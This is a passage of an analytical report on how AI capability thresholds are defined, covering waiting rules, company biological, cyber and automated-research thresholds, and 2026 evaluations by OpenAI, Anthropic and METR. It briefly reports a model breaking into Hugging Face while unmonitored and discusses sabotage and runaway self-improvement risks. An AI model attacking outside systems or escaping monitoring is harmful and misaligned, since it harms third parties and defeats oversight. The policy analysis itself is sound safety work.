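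But "significantly greater" needs a baseline. Suppose a law counts a gain of 10% on some agreed index as significant, and a company improves its model by 4% a month. If each model is compared with the one before, the company never has to wait, even though its model is 60% better after a year. Comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait would fix this, because the third monthly improvement would bring the total gain to 12.5% and trigger a new wait.

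The law also has to say whether a company's new model is compared with its own previous model or with the best in the industry. If company A's best model scores 100 and company B goes from 60 to 90, B has improved by half but is still behind A. Comparing B's new model with its previous one makes B wait, which gives its staff time to study an unfamiliar model. Comparing it with the industry's best lets B carry on, which is reasonable if the only worry is one company getting far ahead. Under either comparison, a company could try to make a new model look less capable by testing it with weaker software, and Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the software can affect the result.

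In Lifland's modelling, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months, though the uncertainty is wide. The 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These estimates assume that the wait applies to every incremental improvement, so the delays would be shorter if "significantly greater" exempted most improvements.

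A relative threshold also doesn't measure danger. An improvement from very weak to weak could trigger it, while a small overall improvement that included the ability to design a pathogen would not. Amodei's plan partly addresses this with separate risk assessments and a government power to block models. The waiting rule is nearly sound as a way to slow self-improvement once a law specifies the index and the comparison, but as it stands, close cases of "significantly greater" can't be decided.

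For a ban on uncontrollable AI, the petition's description and the 2025 bill's definition include too little, and the first part of the 2026 definition includes too much. The British bill and the second part of the 2026 definition cover roughly the right systems, but no one can tell before training, when it matters most, whether a system will meet them. A future machine could meet any of these definitions. Covering no existing system is a fault only in the definitions based on the power to overthrow human authority, because the first proof that a system meets one could be the disaster itself.

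## Company thresholds for biological and cyber risk

Evaluators can check before release whether a system helps a biology graduate make a weapon, whereas nobody can safely wait to see whether it will overthrow a government. Several AI companies base their safety policies on abilities that can be checked this way. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. The biological and cyber thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't use the term AGI.

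All three companies intend their thresholds to cover roughly the same models, those that, without extra safeguards, would make a mass-casualty attack or a crippling cyberattack much more likely.

### Help for whom, and to do what

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a High level, which requires safeguards before release, and a Critical level, which also requires them during development. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) has a single misuse level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That level is based on "uplift", the extra ability that a model gives people.

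| Biological threshold | Who gets help | Compared with | How much help | Level of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Not stated | "Significantly help" | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Replaces a world-leading specialist | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
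| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | "Meaningful" assistance | Known biological or chemical threats |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model can do the work itself | Not stated | Enables the expert, or completes the whole process | A highly dangerous new threat, or a regulated one if the model works alone |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Not stated in the definition | Enough to add expected harm | "Severe scale" |

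Anthropic and OpenAI both set their lower threshold at helping novices, presumably because there are so many of them. The world has tens of millions of science graduates, while Anthropic puts the number of world-leading weapons specialists in the hundreds. But past attackers often had skills between those two levels. The FBI attributed the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 to a scientist at an army laboratory, and the cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995 had trained chemists. A model might save a working microbiologist a year of effort on a known weapon, yet give advice a novice couldn't follow and be unable to replace a leading specialist. Such a model would meet neither of Anthropic's thresholds and probably neither of OpenAI's. Google DeepMind's wording would cover it, because that wording refers to an attacker's resources, not their training.

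The companies also set very different levels of harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's standard for novel weapons is COVID-19, which killed at least seven million people. A new weapon that could kill 50,000 people, far more than any terrorist attack has, would fall well below that standard. If only an expert team could use the model to make it, the model wouldn't meet Anthropic's threshold for known weapons either. OpenAI's High threshold includes too much if read literally, because "known" threats include crude poisons that could hurt only a few people. The framework's general definition of severe harm presumably excludes those.

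None of the companies gives a number for how much help is too much. Two evaluators could agree that a model raises a novice's chance of success from one in 1,000 to one in 500, and still disagree about whether that is "significant". Google DeepMind's reference to expected harm at least shows what they would have to work out:

$$\text{added harm} = \text{attempts} \times \text{increase in chance of success} \times \text{deaths per success}$$

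Nobody knows how many people would try, but if there were ten attempts a year and each success killed 10,000 people, raising the chance of success from one in 1,000 to one in 500 would add 100 expected deaths a year.

### Thresholds for hacking

OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity covers models that remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. A model is Critical if, "without human intervention", it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many important and hardened systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Google DeepMind's cyber level covers models that give enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale.

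Although Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, the company gave only selected organisations access to its Mythos Preview model in April 2026 because the model was so good at finding software flaws. A company can act without a threshold, but outsiders then have no commitment to hold it to when it develops its next model.

OpenAI has used its cyber thresholds more. In February 2026, it released the first model that it treated as High, and its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the first general-purpose one, released in March. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, designates GPT-6 Astra as the company's first Critical model.

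Designating Astra required a lot of judgement about the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI worried that answers had leaked into Astra's training data and built another test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. A perfect score also suggests that a benchmark is no longer useful, which Sarma and colleagues say often happens to leading benchmarks within two years. In expert-led assessments, Astra then found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system that were both well defended.

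Those systems are important, but two aren't obviously "many". OpenAI also described Astra as working "without a person guiding each step", which is a weaker condition than "without human intervention". OpenAI therefore seems to have read its own definition broadly. Erring in that direction is safer, and a literal reading would be odd because a model that found only the most serious flaws would fail the "all severity levels" condition.

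The more worrying case is the model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI had not yet designated any model as Critical, the level that requires safeguards throughout development. The breach shows that a model can attack an outside company before anyone has placed it at that level. It doesn't show that the threshold is wrong for catastrophes, since the harm was nowhere near thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

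### What else changed in 2026

According to Anthropic (2026), the company added an upper biological threshold in March 2025 for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs". In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with a threshold for models that could significantly help expert-backed teams make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. In May, it lowered the required harm to the level of COVID-19 but raised the required help, so that a model must now be able to substitute for a scarce specialist. The May version therefore covers some models that the February version missed and excludes others that the February version covered. Anthropic also removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its thresholds in 2026.

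In February, Anthropic made a bigger change to what happens when a model crosses a threshold. It had previously committed to reducing the risks from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its rivals did. It now separates its own plans from a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

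OpenAI kept the thresholds in its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* but found that the rest of the document no longer met its needs. In May 2026 it published a separate framework for its legal duties, where it called the *Preparedness Framework* "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was planning to revise the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company needs a broader approach because developing and testing a model internally has become riskier.

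### When nobody can rule it out

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled out that any earlier model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make such weapons. It could no longer rule this out for Claude Opus 4, though it had not established that the model could provide such help.

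One reason was a trial in which small groups of people spent up to two days writing a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4, without its safeguards, scored 63%. The higher score doesn't show that anyone could carry out the plan.

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force, a model could stay under the weaker safeguards only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. In practice, this changed the criterion from whether a model can significantly help a novice to whether it might be able to, given the available evidence. The broader criterion should include every model that has the ability, but it will also include some that don't. Anthropic accepted this to avoid leaving out models that have it.

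This makes sense when a missed danger costs far more than a false alarm. Suppose safeguards cost $100 million a year. Suppose also that a model with the ability, if left without them, adds a one-in-100 chance each year of an attack that does $200 billion in damage. The expected loss is $2 billion a year. If the safeguards would prevent it, they are worth having whenever the chance that the model has the ability is above

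$$\frac{\$0.1\text{ billion}}{\$2\text{ billion}} = 5\%$$

A company that waited until it was 50% sure would act much too late. The numbers are invented, but for most plausible numbers, the probability at which the company should act is still well below 50%.

A precautionary rule also lets a company apply a threshold without knowing whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic couldn't determine before release whether Opus 4 would help a novice make a weapon, only that its tests no longer ruled this out. The rule also gives developers a reason to test thoroughly, because they must treat a model as over the threshold if they can't rule that out.

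False alarms still burden legitimate users. In a test on ordinary traffic, an early version of Anthropic's filters refused an extra 0.38% of requests and added about 24% to the cost of running the model. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards may stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. These burdens will spread, because every strong new model will eventually do too well on the tests for anyone to rule out the danger. The precautionary label will then apply to all of them and won't distinguish the most dangerous ones.

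A false alarm is much more disruptive at OpenAI's Critical level, because the framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. The company had already paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, and it held back a large training run until 28 August while it strengthened its protections. It released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the warning. Whether that was long enough depends on the quality of the safeguards, which OpenAI itself judged to be sufficient.

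### Better answers and better laboratory work

A company can't run a realistic weapons trial, so it relies on substitutes. OpenAI uses automated tests, which it calls proxies, and sets scores in advance that indicate a model may have reached a threshold. An internal group then weighs all the evidence and can ask for more, including laboratory studies.

The proxies alone would suggest that novices already have expert help. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) covers practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored 44%. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026), novices with AI models were about four times as accurate on long, computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet.

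The results differ when people have to do physical laboratory work. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Together, the tasks resembled part of the work of producing a virus. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, and those assessing the results didn't know who had used AI.

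| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but the group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further through the steps. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have lowered people's chances somewhat or more than doubled them.

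So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate, about ten people in its group would have finished instead of four, and the difference from the five in the other group would probably still not have been significant. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and those of late 2026 are much better. It is therefore weak evidence that today's models are safe, though it is good evidence that a model can score highly on written questions and still give little help in the lab.

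A low test score is a good reason to rule out the danger, because a model that can't answer basic questions about a procedure is unlikely to guide a novice through it. A high score is weaker evidence of danger, since it shows only that one obstacle is gone. The novice may still lack equipment, manual skill or the ability to notice that an experiment has failed.

### Kimi and the continuous scale

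Hacking tests resemble real hacking more closely than biology quizzes resemble laboratory work, because hacking tests and real hacking both happen on a computer. But a score from 0% to 100% doesn't by itself separate safe models from dangerous ones.

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. The Next Web reported in "Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills" (October 2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model scored 33%.

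| Way of describing the change | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of tasks solved | Down by about a tenth |
| Share of tasks failed | Doubled, from 9.5% to 19% |
| Improvement over the previous model | About five sixths of it remains |

A threshold of 85% would classify the filtered model as safe and the unfiltered one as dangerous. A threshold of 50% would classify both as dangerous, and one of 95% would classify both as safe. The scores alone don't justify any of these thresholds. It also matters which tasks the model can no longer do. If they were the hardest ones, on which real attacks depend, the filtering may have done a lot of good. If Kimi lost a random selection, an attacker could often make up for it by trying again.

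A sensible threshold would mark a change in the world, such as the point where an attacker no longer needs a skilled colleague, because many more people can then attack. Evaluators could look for that point by giving amateurs a model and finding the score at which they begin to complete whole attacks in a sealed test network. The threshold should be somewhat lower than that score, since users keep finding ways to get more out of a model. OpenAI treats any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do.

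The margin should be wider for Kimi because Moonshot published the model's parameters in November 2026, so anyone can now train it on the missing material. OpenAI says evaluators should test a model after such retraining if its developer plans to release the parameters. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) showed that models trained without certain biological texts resisted extensive retraining on them. But Kimi's lost hacking skill may be easier to restore, because hacking overlaps much more with ordinary programming. The score after retraining is the one to compare with the threshold, and it could be closer to 90.5% than to 81%.

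Several thresholds may work better than one. OpenAI used to rate models as Low, Medium, High or Critical, but removed the lower two levels in 2025 because they didn't affect its decisions in practice. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* argues that those levels were useful as part of a scale that helped people think about how dangerous each model was. If safeguards also increased in small steps, a model just below a threshold would get only slightly weaker protection than one just above it, so misplacing the threshold would matter less.

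### Baselines that move

A threshold based on uplift depends on what people could do without the model. If each model is compared with whatever else is available at the time, the baseline rises with every release, and small increases can add up to a large danger. The same can happen under a waiting rule that compares each model only with the last one. OpenAI and Anthropic prevent this by using a fixed baseline, which is the tools of 2021 for OpenAI and the AI models of 2023 for Anthropic.

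Policies that measure uplift against a 2021 baseline are hard to test because researchers can't fully recreate that baseline today. People who search the web now often see an AI-written answer above the results, and many pages were written with AI too. A trial that gives its control group "only the internet" therefore measures less uplift than a comparison with 2021 would. Researchers could block AI answers and restrict people to older pages, but they can't remove what participants have already learned from chatbots.

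The baseline in OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold moves in another way, because a "hardened" system is one with good defences by current standards. If companies use AI to repair their software, a model that could break into hardened systems in 2026 may fail against those of 2028. This change is reasonable because the danger has fallen, at least for updated systems.

A baseline that depends on how other companies behave is harder to justify. OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly and remain more protective than the rival. The last condition is weak if the rival has published its model's parameters, because users can strip out most protections. The main limit on reducing safeguards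 is then the condition about overall risk.

Anthropic allows a similar argument, which it calls marginal risk analysis. A company can argue that its model adds little danger because similar models already exist. Suppose three companies have equally helpful models, and an attacker has a 10% chance of success with any of them and a 2% chance with none. Withdrawing one model would leave the chance at 10%, because the attacker could use another. Each company can truthfully say that its marginal risk is zero, although together the three models raise the chance from 2% to 10%. A definition that covered only models with a high marginal risk would cover none of them.

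Anthropic answers that a careful company that stops alone may leave the least careful one in the lead. That could well be true, but it is a reason to keep releasing models despite the danger, and it doesn't make them less dangerous. Anthropic mostly respects this distinction. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, and its board and an independent trust must approve any decision that relies heavily on marginal risk. A law could go further by applying to all three companies at once.

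### Are specific dangers easier to define?

Schuett's advice to name the risk instead of defining intelligence works fairly well here. Hong and colleagues could test whether models help novices in a laboratory, and the result could count against a company's claim. No comparable experiment could settle whether a model outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work". A model that can't read a clock may still help a hacker, and these thresholds can cover it without anyone deciding whether it is generally intelligent.

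A list of dangers covers only those a company thought of and chose to include. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, partly because it didn't fit the definition of severe harm, and Anthropic has no threshold for hacking. A general definition might cover a danger that nobody has listed. Companies can add to their lists, but usually only after somebody has noticed the danger.

Naming a specific danger is also easier than separating it from general ability. Moonshot removed material about attacks, but Kimi kept most of its improvement at hacking, presumably because a model that is good with software can also find ways to break it. Developers who keep improving their models at programming will probably cross cyber thresholds even if they don't want to.

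Anthropic's biological thresholds, and probably OpenAI's, miss models that mainly help people with middling expertise. Anthropic's also miss models that help only expert teams make novel weapons that would kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions. Applied with precaution, the novice thresholds cover some harmless models, which is reasonable because they also catch the dangerous ones. OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold is too narrow for accidents during development. Anthropic's policy doesn't define dangerous hacking ability, so it can't be right or wrong about which models have it. None of the thresholds is impossible to meet, and OpenAI has concluded that Astra meets one of the most demanding. Companies can't determine before release whether a model gives a novice "significant" or "meaningful" help with a weapon, so in practice they decide whether they can rule it out.

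## Company thresholds for automated AI research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also set thresholds for AI that does AI research, whose main user is the company itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that faster AI research could make all the other dangers in the policy develop very quickly. A company might then have a model that can design weapons before it has finished preparing for a model without that ability.

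Another worry is that people will lose track of what the models are doing. If AI does most of the research, it also produces much of the evidence people use to judge whether the next model is safe. These two worries call for somewhat different definitions, because AI could do most of a laboratory's research without making progress any faster.

### From one junior researcher to the whole staff

| Company and date | What the AI has to do |
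|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher"; at a higher level, cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | "Compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | "Fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", or plausibly be why progress has doubled in pace |
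| OpenAI, April 2025, High | Help as much as giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, April 2025, Critical | Be "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Significantly speed up AI research, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress, or automate all of it at a fraction of the human cost |
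| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Make AI progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast, or automate any Google team that works on AI capabilities |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The same, but with "historical rates" as the comparison and no number |

Anthropic defines "double the rate of progress" as two years' worth of normal progress in one year. Progress compounds, so if a normal year makes training nine times as effective, a year at double the rate makes it 81 times as effective. The replacement test also requires the models to do the staff's work for no more than about five times what the staff cost.

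OpenAI's test requires progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, which is much harder to meet than Anthropic's doubling. OpenAI's test can also only be met late, because the faster pace must last "several months". If that means three, the company will already have made progress that would have taken 15 months at the 2024 pace. The other half of OpenAI's definition, a superhuman research scientist, is meant to give earlier warning, but OpenAI doesn't specify how to recognise one.

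### Revised as models got closer

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling out this capability was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it published a rewritten policy without the entry-level threshold.

In April it clarified the new wording. Readers had noticed that doubling the rate of progress could mean doubling the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic explained that it meant progress in what AI can do. The difference is large. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double overall progress:

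1. Progress comes from better methods and from more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times.
3. Easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour still, perhaps ten times as much.

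Cotra acknowledges that the figures are rough, but if they are even half right, AI would double researchers' productivity long before it doubled the pace of progress.

Anthropic revised the threshold again in July. Under the revision, the threshold is not crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. For example, if good ideas became so scarce that progress would have fallen by half without AI, but AI kept it at its old pace, AI would be doubling the rate of progress without crossing the threshold. Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace doesn't suggest. It also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

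A revision repairs a definition if its author can point to something that the old wording wrongly included or excluded. Nyāya philosophers, for example, could point to a new pot that had no colour yet. If the author can only point to a model that is about to qualify, the revision looks like evasion. The April change passes this test, because a laboratory whose staff work twice as fast may be progressing only slightly faster than before. The July change passes if the threshold is meant to detect runaway progress, but if it is meant to detect when people stop understanding how their models are made, the new wording excludes the kind of laboratory that should cause concern.

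Dropping the entry-level threshold looks worse. Anthropic could hardly tell whether a model had crossed it, and removed it. When the company had the same difficulty with biological weapons in 2025, it applied the stronger safeguards anyway. In its defence, Anthropic kept much of what the threshold required. Crossing it would have required a written case that the model was unlikely to sabotage the company's work, and Anthropic had already promised such reports for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. The July policy also has a separate threshold for AI that a company relies on heavily and that could plausibly commit sabotage.

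Google DeepMind changed its example from tripling to doubling, then removed it. The lower number made the threshold stricter, but removing it left outsiders with little to hold the company to. OpenAI has not changed its wording since April 2025, which at least makes it easy to compare with the evidence.

### How to calculate a time horizon

The best-known measure of progress towards these thresholds is the time horizon. The evaluator METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR pays people with relevant skills to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time:

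$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the time a task takes a person, *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If a model has a horizon of 16 hours and *β* is 1, it completes 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks.

METR gave Claude Opus 4.5, for example, a time horizon of four hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a co-author of the paper. Models have improved quickly since, so the longest horizons are probably well above that now.

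A horizon of nearly five hours refers to how long the tasks take human testers, and the model may finish such a task in one hour. It doesn't mean that the model can do whatever an employee does in an afternoon, because METR's testers are new to each task and may take longer than an employee would. In the 2025 paper, hired programmers took five to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's software as the people who maintained it. Tasks with checkable answers also leave out deciding what to ask, which is a large part of research.

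None of the three companies uses a time horizon as its threshold. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique posted online, proposes that OpenAI should halt when the horizon reaches two months, as measured by an independent body. Two months is about 340 working hours, or 70 times the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5. A limit in hours is far clearer than "a superhuman research-scientist agent", but measuring it would require timing people on tasks that long. Timing three people on each of fifty two-month tasks would take 25 years of paid work, and the model might well be replaced before the results were ready.

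### What the figures of 2026 meet

Anthropic stated in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, as Infobae reported in "Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September" (October 2026). No company uses share of code as its threshold, though people often cite it as a sign that AI research is becoming automated. Defining automated research this way would include far too much, because compilers generate nearly all the machine code that computers run and are not considered to do computer science.

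The amount of code has a similar problem. According to the same filing, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Cotra reports that Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times, and METR estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before. The baselines differ, but most of the gap probably comes from the parts of research other than writing code. If coding took half of a researcher's time and became instant, the researcher would be only twice as fast. A reader discussing an estimate by METR's Thomas Kwa gives another reason for the gap, which is that when code is easier to produce, a team can try more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

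In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The increase is large, but the level is uncertain because Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings and the share depends on how one counts work, as does the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter.

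OpenAI had set a different goal, an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met this goal, and defined the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no minimum success rate and no limit on how much direction the system may need. Humans intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

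The follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026), estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them without help, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs, but *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) stresses that they failed at 75% of jobs that involved writing complex code for running models. A human intern with this record would be useful but would need supervision when writing such code.

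Research also needs judgement about which ideas to pursue. In its September post, OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities and decided which ideas and results to follow up, and that high-level planning made up a minimal share of its agents' output. That share is weak evidence that the agents do little planning, since a plan takes far fewer words than a program. But if people still make those choices, AI can't yet replace a laboratory's whole research staff. This is weaker evidence that AI can't replace an entry-level researcher, who usually works on questions somebody else has chosen.

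| Wording | Met in late 2026? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Writes most of the code (nobody's threshold) | Yes | Over 90% at Anthropic |
| "Research intern" (OpenAI's goal) | Yes, according to OpenAI | It can do some tasks of a few days, with direction |
| A mid-career assistant for every researcher | Probably | OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October |
| An entry-level researcher, fully automated | Probably not | Agents fail about half of two-to-four-hour tasks without help |
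| Double the pace, plausibly because of AI | Too close to call | METR's estimate is 1.9 times |
| Five times the pace of 2024, for months | Probably not | The same estimate |
| Anthropic's whole research staff | No | METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions alone to the most important parts of training |

At OpenAI's customer prices, $2,400 a day is about $550,000 over a working year. A company could waste that much, but that sum would buy a good deal of mid-career help.

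Full replacement of research staff is too demanding a threshold to serve as a warning. Suppose AI did 95% of a laboratory's research work almost instantly, but people still had to do the other 5%, such as choosing which large training runs to pay for. The laboratory could work up to 20 times as fast without having replaced its staff. Anthropic addresses this by adding a test of doubled progress. Adding a test is the usual way to fix a definition that includes too little, but this one is harder to apply.

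### The laboratory without AI

Anthropic's policy uses the past as a baseline to estimate how much AI speeds up the company's research. It compares the current pace with the pace the company would expect and with the fastest it has sustained without much help from AI. Knowing the actual speedup would require comparing Anthropic with an identical company that had no AI tools, and no such company exists.

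METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) took eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It draws on about fifteen interviews and on internal data about benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. The main measure is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

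METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If so, progress without AI would still have sped up a little, to 1.18 times its old pace, and AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Other assumptions about the missing comparison give very different answers:

| Pace without AI (old pace = 1) | Observed pace | Speed-up due to AI |
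|---|---|---|
| 0.5, because ideas are running out | 1.9 | 3.8 times |
| 1, no change | 1.9 | 1.9 times |
| 1.18, from METR's guess | 1.9 | 1.6 times |
| 1.5, because of other improvements | 1.9 | 1.3 times |

Comparing progress with past rates is an unreliable way to detect automated AI research, because progress has sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on Epoch's own index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when laboratories turned to models that reason at length before they answer. AI was doing little AI research then. That speedup would have nearly met a threshold based on acceleration alone. It would also have nearly met Google DeepMind's threshold, which compares progress with "historical rates", if that threshold didn't also require AI to have caused the change.

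Anthropic avoids that mistake by asking whether it is plausible that automation is a substantial cause. The word "plausible" makes the condition fairly easy to meet, which suits a warning. The doubling is harder to establish. In November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it. The estimate of 1.9 has such a wide range that it supports either view. Amodei's proposed wait doesn't have this problem, because it compares finished models with one another.

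Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation puts extremely powerful systems less than a year away, as does Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The extrapolation assumes that each speed-up helps produce the next without meeting a bottleneck. METR observed no obvious bottleneck, which gives this assumption some support, but benchmark scores on well-specified tasks may not reveal a bottleneck in advance.

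### Who does the measuring

A company takes on extra obligations when one of its models crosses a threshold it has set, so it has a reason to conclude that the model hasn't. Anthropic, for example, decides for itself whether a model has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. If one has, the company's policy requires outside review of any risk report with important redactions.

Outside reviewers can find flaws in a company's risk assessment. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion because other evidence supported it, but found that Anthropic's argument did not. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up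 research before fully automating it. People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. AI tools are far better now, but that doesn't improve people's ability to judge their own speed.

In the August report, Anthropic was closer to the threshold. It said publicly that AI was speeding up its progress, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version, whose details became public only through METR, gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk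 Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the threshold.

Readers still can't check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic says the details could speed up other developers. That is a fair reason, since the threshold is about faster AI research, but the redactions also protect the company's lead. Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment, and it disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. It also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. A government inspector with a legal right to see the evidence would not have that worry, and could keep the details secret as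 bank supervisors do.

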